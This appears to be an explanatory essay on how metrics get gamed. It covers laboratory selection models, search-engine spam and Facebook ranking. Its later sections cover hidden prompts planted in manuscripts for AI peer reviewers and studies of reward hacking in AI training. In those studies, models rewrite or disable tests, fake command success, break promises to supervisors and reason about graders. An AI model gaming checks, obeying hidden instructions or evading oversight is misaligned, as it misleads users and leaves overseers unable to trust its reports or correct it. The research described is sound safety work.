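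In one computer simulation, laboratories test hypotheses and publish positive results. Careful work produces fewer false positives but takes longer. As old laboratories close, the laboratories with the best publication records start new ones, which inherit their methods with small random changes. No laboratory in the model chooses its methods strategically or tries to copy a rival.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and every laboratory detects 80 per cent of the true ones. A careful laboratory tests 100 hypotheses a year and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones. On average, it publishes 8 correct results and 4.5 false ones. A hasty laboratory tests 120 hypotheses and wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the false ones, so it publishes 9.6 correct results and 21.6 false ones. It publishes 2.5 times as many results as the careful laboratory, but 69 per cent of them are wrong, compared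 with 36 per cent of the careful laboratory's.

If laboratories started new ones in proportion to their publications, the ratio of hasty to careful laboratories would grow 2.5-fold each generation. Starting from 1 per cent, hasty laboratories would make up half the field after five generations and about 99 per cent after ten. They could spread this way even if the people running them sincerely believed every result they published and, like the cycling program, had no understanding of the score.

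The share of hasty laboratories in this example follows the same S-shaped curve as copying without detection, so a rising curve can't be used to tell whether hasty methods spread through selection or deliberate imitation. Smaldino and McElreath's model doesn't test this either, because it assumes that laboratories inherit their methods. Real students pick up habits from their supervisors, but they also imitate successful rivals and find their own shortcuts when a deadline is close.

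For real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath reviewed about 60 years of research on statistical power (the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists) in the behavioural sciences. Power had not improved, despite repeated advice to increase it. Selection may have cancelled out the effect of the advice, but scientists may also have ignored it.

Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged a coding error in the simulation in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*. Laboratories repeated earlier studies at a fixed starting rate instead of at their own rates, so a laboratory's willingness to replicate could not affect its success. They say that the paper's conclusions hold after correction. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023) describes an attempt to rebuild the model without the original authors' involvement. Such a rebuild can show that the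 model works as described, but not that real laboratories behave like the simulated ones.

Braganza's model combines selection with individual choice. Competitors who score badly risk being replaced by imitators of those who score well, but each competitor also has some desire to serve the goal. The simulations suggest that corruption settles at a level that depends on how informative the proxy is about the goal and how strong this desire is. Corruption also levels off in the copying model, but because of detection rather than the competitors' own motives.

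Much of the hasty laboratory's advantage exists because only positive results count. If journals published every result and employers valued them all equally, the hasty laboratory would have 120 publications to the careful one's 100. Its advantage would shrink from 2.5-fold to 1.2-fold, and hasty laboratories would need about 25 generations instead of five to grow from 1 per cent to half the field. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* (2019) points out that journals have become more willing to publish negative results. Some also accept studies based on the research plan, before anyone knows the outcome. But a negative result may still help a scientist's career less than a positive one, and the larger that difference, the more of the hasty laboratory's advantage remains.

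## How content adapts to ranking systems

Ranking systems select among web pages and posts much as universities select among laboratories. A page that ranks well gets readers and earns money, so its publisher makes more like it and other publishers copy it. Publishers can rewrite a page overnight, so web content can adapt much faster than research methods.

### Signals

Real search engines use many signals besides the number of links to a page. Signals are measurable features that tend to correlate with usefulness, such as how well the page's words match a query, which sites link to it and how good the rest of its site is. A formula combines the signals into a score, and the engine sorts pages by that score.

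Google keeps its formula secret, so publishers have to infer which signals matter. They can change one feature on some of their pages and watch the rankings, although Google bans software that checks rankings automatically without permission. They can also learn from leaks and official advice. Internal Google documents that became public in May 2024 named more than 14,000 attributes but didn't give their weights. If Google recommends that product reviews include evidence of testing, a site that has tested nothing can add a paragraph claiming that it has.

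Some of what publishers believe about ranking systems is wrong. Several companies sell "authority" scores for websites, but according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), these scores don't correspond to any signal that Google uses. A publisher who pays to raise one is optimizing for another company's guess about how Google ranks sites.

### PageRank and link farms

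Google's founders and their colleagues described its original ranking method in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). Unlike a simple link count, PageRank gives a link from an important page more weight than a link from an obscure one. In one common version, every page gets 0.15 points for existing and passes on 85 per cent of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to:

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × the sum, over all linking pages, of (that page's score / its number of links).

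The score is proportional to how often a reader would land on the page by following links at random, with a 15 per cent chance at each step of jumping to a random page instead. The average score is about 1.

Suppose nobody links to the shopkeeper's page, so it scores 0.15. The shopkeeper creates 200 empty pages that each link only to the shop. Each empty page also scores 0.15 and passes on 0.1275, which raises the shop's score to 0.15 + 200 × 0.1275 = 25.65. Gaining as much honestly would take links from about 300 average pages with ten links each. If the shop links back to all 200 pages, its score rises to about 92, because those pages return most of the score they receive from it. This arrangement, called a link farm, works even though PageRank gives each empty page little weight, because the shopkeeper can make many of them at almost no cost.

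### Paid links and content farms

A publisher can also buy links from respected pages, which are harder to distinguish from sincere recommendations than links from a ring of empty sites. By 2002 a company called SearchKing was openly brokering links at prices that depended on PageRank. Google lowered SearchKing's own score within months, and a court later dismissed the company's lawsuit. Google went on to penalise individual sellers and adjust its treatment of links, but Penguin, its best-known automatic measure against manipulative links, did not come until April 2012.

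Google's current rules prohibit exchanging money, goods or free products for links to raise a ranking, as well as excessive link swapping. Google allows paid links as advertising if the page's code labels them so that they pass on no ranking credit. It warns that when an update cancels the effect of spammy links, the site can't regain whatever benefit those links had brought.

Content farms exploited relevance instead of links. They looked for phrases that many people searched for and paid freelancers a few dollars to write an article on each. By 2009 the best known of them, Demand Media, was producing thousands of articles and videos a day. Many of the articles matched the query closely but contained little useful information. In February 2011 Google released its Panda update, which demoted sites with a lot of thin content. Google said the update noticeably affected about 12 per cent of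 searches in the United States. By then, content farms had been a large business for at least a year, and probably longer.

### A year of product-review searches

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked searches for product reviews closely enough to see what happened between updates. They chose reviews because many review sites earn a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something, so these sites profit from a high ranking whether or not they have tested the product.

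The researchers wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. They did this first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, when Google made eleven substantial updates. For comparison, they ran the queries through ChatNoir, a simple research search engine that matches words in a fixed collection of web pages.

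Pages with commission links made up 29 per cent of Startpage's results, about 42 per cent of Bing's and DuckDuckGo's, and 18 per cent of ChatNoir's. In the fixed collection as a whole, the share was 2.35 per cent. On average, pages nearer the top of the commercial results had more commission links and were longer and more repetitive. These are averages over very many pages and are weak evidence of why a particular page ranked where it did.

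Google's updates removed spam. Sites that published machine-made product lists often disappeared from the results immediately or within two weeks of an update. Larger review farms also dropped out, but some came back. The number of commission links on the most link-heavy pages fell after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, but gradually rose again between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues describe the improvements as mostly short-lived but don't say exactly how long they lasted. The main updates on their timeline were three weeks to five months apart, so the recovery seems to have taken weeks or months.

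The answer to the question in the paper's title is therefore mixed. Google's results contained somewhat less commission spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing's most link-heavy pages still had many commission links in August 2023, but almost 70 per cent fewer than in February. But the vocabulary of the pages became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines, which the researchers take as a sign of declining quality.

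None of these measures directly shows whether readers were well served. A careful reviewer can also earn commissions, and a guide to anvils may have to repeat the word "anvil". The study covers a single year and a genre that attracts spam, so it can't support conclusions about search in general. It also has no comparison group unaffected by the updates. Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell, for example, whether Bing had cracked down on spam or had benefited because spam sites closed after losing their Google traffic. ChatNoir is also a flawed baseline, because hardly anyone designs pages to rank well on it.

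### Mass-produced pages and borrowed reputation

In March 2024 Google announced new spam policies against practices that it said had grown in popularity. One covers pages produced in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings. Google already had a rule against automatically generated text, but it was often unclear whether a person or a program had written a page. The new rule applies either way. It came 15 months after ChatGPT's public release and about 15 years after human content farms became common, so the length of the delay depends on which of them Google was responding to. The practice has continued. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes an August 2026 update that reportedly targeted mass-produced AI pages.

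Another policy targets borrowed reputation. Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site, which is reasonable when the same people write all of it. A casino promoter can exploit this assumption by paying a medical website to host a page on the best casinos. Google announced the policy two months before it took effect in May 2024, to give site owners time to comply.

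Google didn't say when the practice became widespread. Bevendorff and colleagues had noticed something similar by September 2023, when magazines were the most common kind of site among those new to the top results. They inferred that adding a low-quality review section to a respectable publication was profitable. That would make the delay at least eight months, but some magazines probably wrote these sections themselves, and the rule covers only outside material.

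Publishers complained that the policy cost them advertising income, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, as medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Since 30 August 2026, Google has not applied manual demotions under this policy to results shown in the European Union, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. It may instead treat the hosted section as a separate site, so that the casino page ranks on its own reputation. This seems to fit the original problem better, because it removes the borrowed reputation without adding a punishment.

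### Facebook's points for interaction

Unlike a search engine, Facebook's News Feed ranks posts for people who haven't asked a question, and it draws much of its evidence from how people react. In January 2018 the company changed the ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen ties between users and improve their well-being. The company also had a commercial reason, since users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, according to internal charts seen by Metz of CNN.

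*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the new system from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Without those adjustments, a holiday photo with 400 likes would earn 400 points, while an attack on a political opponent with 50 likes and 20 furious comments that counted as significant would earn 650.

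In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing far better than posts about self-care or animals, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content. One successful BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook researchers that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent because of the change in Facebook's ranking. Spanish parties also said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement.

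These witnesses had an interest in blaming the ranking. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that publishes insults may prefer to blame Facebook for them. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse.

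Evidence from outside the company is weaker. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study of American party pages that found a shift in the Republicans' favour in late 2018. The researchers said they couldn't establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

The change did bring some benefits. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Comments also declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests. The ranking largely worked if the goal was engagement. But angry comments also raised the proxy, and they probably worked against the goal if it was well-being.

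In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing how far posts spread to people with no connection to the original poster. In spring 2020 the company gave less weight to predicted comments and reshares further down the chain, but only for civic and health information and in a few countries. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it caused a material loss of interactions. Facebook had introduced the points as a means to well-being, but a fix for their side effects now had to avoid reducing the points themselves. In August 2021, almost three years after Peretti's email, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

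Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the reporters that any optimisation gets exploited in some ways and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. A spokesman said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, though few of the critics had claimed it was. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) responded to the whole series of articles on Facebook's behalf. He rejected the allegation that the company ignored inconvenient research and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweighed their benefits, but he didn't discuss the 2018 change.

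### Pages written for AI assistants

An AI assistant with web search retrieves pages, writes an answer from them and cites some as sources. Few people click on those sources. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1 per cent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a cited source, while 15 per cent clicked on an ordinary result when there was no summary. A company therefore gains more from having the assistant recommend its product than from a link. The business of securing such recommendations is called generative engine optimisation (GEO).

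Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, investigated one GEO network in China. They invented a company, paid a vendor to promote it, and used the accounts that published the vendor's articles to find more accounts. They found 1,985 accounts on three platforms and about 466,000 articles that they judged to be paid promotion. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account had only nine followers, so the network's operators apparently relied on search engines and assistants to find the articles.

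Ranked lists and similar buying guides grew from 16 per cent of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2025, as Chinese assistants added web search. Most of this growth came from new accounts, whereas the Polish party had changed its own posts. Accounts that started in 2025 published half of that year's articles, and 79 per cent of those were lists. Among accounts active in both years, the median share of lists rose only from 7 to 10 per cent.

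Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American assistants questions that the network was targeting. Network accounts had written 4.5 per cent of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20 per cent, but some of those pages were surely genuine coverage. Both figures would be lower for questions that nobody had paid to influence.

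In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52 per cent of answers and the leading brands in 68 per cent. This doesn't show how much the articles helped, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without them. Clients that published more weren't named more often. A demonstration on Chinese national television in March 2026 is better evidence that the method can work. In it, a GEO service got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days.

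After the broadcast, the share of the network's Bilibili articles with ranking titles fell from 50 per cent in December 2025 to 18 per cent in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month didn't fall. A bicycle brand's campaign kept using rankings until September, then changed within days. Many of its new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing. Chinese regulators had just issued a bulletin against GEO marketing, but Tang and colleagues couldn't link it to the campaign's change.

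Much of the advice on generative engine optimisation (GEO) probably doesn't work. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) analysed 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18 per cent more citations. Within the same website, pages with such a block received 3 per cent fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Popular sites tend to have these blocks and get more citations for other reasons, so consultants who study successful pages could spread an exploit that has never worked. Pages whose paragraphs closely matched people's questions did get more citations even within a site, though the study is observational.

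A citation in an AI answer may help a company less than it appears to. Some companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first. Lily Ray, a search consultant, checked 100 queries about business software and found that in 83 per cent of the cases where Google's AI answers cited one of these lists, they did not recommend the company that published it (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). The list could even help the rivals it mentioned. The sample is small, and Ray sells advice to companies with ranking problems.

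On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers in search. PPC Land (2026) describes this as applying existing rules rather than adding new ones. Google (2026) also published a guide that month to correct common misconceptions about generative engine optimization (GEO). In October it expanded its guidelines to cover a new category of spam that people post on other sites (Montti, 2026, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*).

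### Hidden text in manuscripts

Early web spammers put white text on a white background so that search engines could read it but visitors couldn't. Some scientists now use the same trick in papers they submit for peer review. Reviewers sometimes give a paper to an AI model, with or without permission, and an author can hide an instruction for the model to write a favourable review.

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that some researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, examined 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. Some contained a short demand for praise, and others a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper. The true number of manuscripts could be higher, because authors can remove the hidden text before they post a public version.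 One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin doesn't find this convincing, since the instructions consistently favoured the authors.

It is unclear how well hidden instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one taken from a real manuscript. The model included negative points despite being told to leave them out, and it gave the paper a very high rating even without the instruction. These results may not hold for other models or more carefully written instructions.

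Publishers have responded in different ways. Lin reports that Elsevier prohibits reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it. The International Conference on Machine Learning declared in 2025 that hidden instructions of this kind are misconduct. In 2026 it hid its own instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, which made AI-written reviews include telltale phrases. It then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway.

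A 2026 workshop paper cited in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) argues that authors can game AI review by revising only a paper's presentation. If these visible changes have the same effect as hidden text, banning hidden text won't help. They are also much harder to prohibit, because journals have always encouraged authors to present their work well.

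## How AI training finds and amplifies exploits

Reinforcement learning automatically makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so nobody has to decide to repeat an exploit, as a web publisher must after finding a trick for ranking higher. An exploit that appears in one attempt in a hundred can become a model's usual behaviour within a few rounds of training, much as hasty laboratories took over the field in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

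### How a rare exploit becomes common

Suppose a model in training writes several attempts at each programming problem, and a program rewards those that pass its tests. In the simplest version, the developer throws away the failed attempts and retrains the model to imitate the rest. Say that 1 per cent of attempts use an exploit that always passes, such as replacing the tests with ones that can't fail. The other 99 per cent are honest and pass 20 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 exploits and 1,980 honest solutions pass, so exploits make up 4.8 per cent of what the model now imitates. If *x* is the exploit's share in one round, its share in the next is

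*x* / (*x* + 0.2 × (1 − *x*)).

An exploit is five times as likely to pass as an honest attempt, so the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows fivefold each round.

| Round | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees it climb from 21 to 89 per cent, while honest solutions nearly disappear.

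The exploit spreads faster when the honest work is harder. If honest attempts passed 80 per cent of the time, the ratio would grow by only a quarter each round, and the exploit would need about 21 rounds to reach half of all attempts instead of three. The example also assumes that the model gets no better at honest work, but real training usually makes it better, which slows the exploit's spread.

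Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A positive score makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. If three honest attempts and one exploit pass out of 16, all four score +1.73. If the problem is so hard that only the exploit passes, it scores +3.87. On such problems, GRPO therefore reinforces the exploit more strongly and reinforces no honest solution alongside it.

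### From learned rewards to automatic tests

Developers ran into a version of this problem before they relied on automatic tests. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models against a reward model that predicted approval, and used a second, more trusted model in place of human judges. As training went on, the scores given by the second model rose and then fell, a pattern called reward-model overoptimisation. Some developers later dropped the separate reward model and trained directly on people's preferences, but researchers found similar behaviour with that method too, as Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*.

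Automatic tests of code and mathematics don't have to predict anyone's approval, but a model can pass them through a loophole. Çağatan and Zhao tested models on small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. With no training on a boat-racing game, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single rewarded tile instead of finishing the lap, rather like the cycling program. When the researchers trained smaller models on such games, the visible reward rose but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They think the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and settled on it before trying anything safer.

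### When exploitation takes over

In the retraining example, the exploit becomes more common from the first round. Under reinforcement learning, a common honest strategy can stay ahead for a while even if its reward is lower. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a simple model in which an exploit receives a reward of 1, honest work receives 0.8 on average and useless attempts receive nothing. The strength with which training reinforces each strategy is the strategy's frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average.

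Suppose an honest attempt earns a reward of 0.8, an attempt that uses the exploit earns 1 and a useless attempt earns 0. If 30 per cent of attempts are honest, 1 per cent use the exploit and the rest are useless, the average reward is 0.25. The push behind each behaviour is its share of attempts multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 for honest work and 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 for the exploit, so honest work grows much faster. Once 99 per cent of attempts are honest and 1 per cent use the exploit, the average is 0.802. Honest work now earns slightly less than average, so only the exploit grows. A run can therefore look safe for a long time before the exploit spreads. Geodesic also found that runs with identical starting points could end differently, depending on which attempts happened to come up first.

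Experiments with language models show similar variation. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own test function. In the others, it could memorise the answers to example tests printed in the problem. The paper defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the loophole.

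A higher starting rate of exploitation didn't always lead to an earlier onset. One reason may be that the researchers also counted failed exploits, which earn little reward and so give training little to amplify. Generating more attempts per problem could also make onset earlier, since a rare exploit was then more likely to appear. Putting easy problems first tended to have the same effect, possibly because this grouped the hard ones later in training, when few honest attempts could compete with exploits.

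SimHack is a simulator that predicts, before training begins, when a model will start exploiting a loophole, whereas the Reward Hacking Benchmark tests models already trained. For each problem, SimHack stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, exploit the loophole or do neither. It draws a batch of attempts, then updates the probabilities according to which ones earned reward. Success on one problem can change behaviour on others, and the researchers estimated these effects from ten runs of the smaller model.

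They then predicted the typical onset for eight recipes on the larger model. The predictions were off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict its other runs did worse, with an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without it, SimHack's average error would rise to about 12.9 per cent.

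Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of the problems. With the four orders they selected, onset came 96.6 per cent later, on average, than with four ordinary ones. That gives a developer more time to stop training, but the exploit still emerges. The predictions also depend on earlier runs with the same set of problems and on a detector that recognises the exploit, so SimHack can't be used to predict a loophole that nobody has found.

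Exploitation can also fade and come back. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. They let the models edit the test function but didn't suggest doing so. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned 3 more. In roughly the first ten training steps, many attempts rewrote the tests but included real checks, which the model's own code failed. From then until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail. Wu and Tang saw this sequence in five runs of each model.

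By the end of training, Phi exploited the tests in 99.9 per cent of attempts and Llama in 78.9 per cent. Without access to the tests, Phi solved only 1.2 per cent of new problems from the same source, compared with 15.2 per cent for a copy that had trained without access.

Wu and Tang think the models returned to the exploit because they were earning too little reward from honest solutions. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, but Llama solved fewer and did return. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct attempts could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to exploiting. This second test is good evidence for their explanation because it reduced the honest reward without making the problems harder. They also suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like during the honest phase,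 but they didn't test this separately.

The remedy in the title uses the model's internal activity. Wu and Tang measured how this activity differs between sentences about taking shortcuts and similar sentences about doing a job properly. They then reduced the reward for attempts that looked more like shortcuts. The better version cut exploitation to 24.9 per cent for Phi and 15.1 per cent for Llama. They acknowledge that stopping the model from editing the tests would generally be simpler.

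### Where the first exploit comes from

Training can amplify an exploit only after some attempt has used it. The exploit may come from text the model was trained on earlier. Before reinforcement learning, for instance, developers often train a model to imitate examples from a stronger one, keeping only those that pass the tests.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tried this with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 example solutions. It occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the filter kept these examples because they passed the test. Fewer than 200 of the final 15,599 examples, about 1.2 per cent, were cheats.

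Without the examples, two of eight models learned to exploit the test during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the examples to models that had not, and some learned to do so within 100 steps. The worst exploited the test in over 96 per cent of attempts in the final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero and several smaller models also resisted. When the researchers removed the exploits from the examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, one of the worst-affected models, exploitation stayed near zero. The model solved about 78 per cent of the problems without exploiting the test, the best result of any version they tried.

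The examples seem to have taught a particular exploit. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, changed the target to a number it could reach. But the behaviour also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3 to 38 per cent. These exploits typically stored the expected answers, so the model had learned more than how to disable one test. An AI judge made these classifications, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. This behaviour matters to developers because models can keep attempting exploits in repaired environments.

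A model can learn to use an exploit during training after reading descriptions of it, without seeing a demonstration. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) trained four open models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described three exploits. During reinforcement learning, with no further hints, the two Olmo models learned to use the exploits, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

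A model can also find its first exploit by chance. If one attempt in a thousand uses the exploit, and each training step generates 256 attempts, the probability that it appears in a given step is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23 per cent. Over 20 steps, the probability rises above 99 per cent.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 without planting any documents about exploits, and both models found many. Golechha and colleagues' GPT-OSS result therefore doesn't mean that the model can't discover exploits. In one environment, Yudelson and Ivanov varied the tests in a way they thought would prevent any single exploit from working on all of them. But GPT-OSS replaced bash, the program that runs the commands, with a dummy that always reported success. It probably didn't find this exploit by blind luck, since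 a model that knows how bash works is much more likely to try it. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before an exploit, while Kimi never announced one.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model can also find an exploit by working out what the grader rewards. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

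The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking, which means acting on a belief about what the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model will behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Ordinary testing can't distinguish such a model from one that shares its developer's goals.

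Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then tested both copies in a scenario where the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs that tool to finish the task.

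A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. These versions come from a stage that trained for capability, without safety training, and the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

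The researchers also tested whether the model had simply become more responsive to authority in general. They gave it harmless choices of coding style in which two authorities preferred different styles. Preference for the grader's style tended to grow during training, while the results for pairs without a grader changed comparatively little. They also tested a GPT-OSS-120b model that other researchers had trained to exploit tests. On average, it shifted 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model. A Kimi K2.5 model with similar training changed far less.

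Reasoning about graders can increase even when training rewards few exploits. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, covers the same stage of o3's training. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Over the same period, successful reward hacking in training stayed very rare. Thinking about hidden tests can also help a model write correct code, so training may reinforce the habit by rewarding honest solutions.

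*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical model, suggests that varied training favours reward-seeking, because reasoning about the grader can help on more tasks than a narrow trick can. Yudelson and Ivanov's results give this only weak support. Their models sought reward more often after training in fairly varied environments, but in unfamiliar environments they often tried a single exploit and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of techniques rather than a general drive for reward, though they say longer training might have changed this.

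### Effects on unrelated behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to exploit tests could make a model behave badly in other situations. They taught models about exploits through planted documents or prompts, then trained them in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to exploit also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that results from narrow training.

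MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the wider bad behaviour by adding a prompt during training that described the exploit as acceptable. The models still exploited the tests. One explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so rewarding cheating strengthens those too. If the prompt permits the exploit, using it is no longer cheating, and rewarding it has less of this effect. Preventing the exploit also worked, as did varied safety training.

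Using a permissive prompt requires control over the training itself. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could give the permission in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented exploits as a way for developers to find and fix faults. The model then praised reward hacking and defended it when challenged. Next, they trained it on 103 programming problems that had deliberately incorrect tests and two available exploits.

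Among models that learned to exploit, the documents made misalignment worse. Average misalignment scores across runs were 0.37 to 0.55 for models that had read the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given neither documents nor permission. A developer who had interviewed the model before training would have concluded that the documents had worked. A permissive prompt kept scores close to those of models that never learned to exploit.

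Other documents did steer later training. When Jose and Stastny used invented documents to link reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, the model gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to reward hack. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. That conclusion is plausible but rests on one model and one training environment. The documents about permission also raised misalignment on one test before any reinforcement learning, so they may have strengthened the association they were meant to weaken.

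Attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got their models to exploit tests consistently, but the wider misalignment varied between models and runs. In one test, where a model could gain influence by framing a colleague for a compliance violation, one run of Olmo-7B did so 65 per cent of the time and another 39 per cent, but the two runs averaged 12.8 and 10 per cent across all the misalignment tests. Jose and Stastny note that the team found no measurable benefit from permissive prompts.

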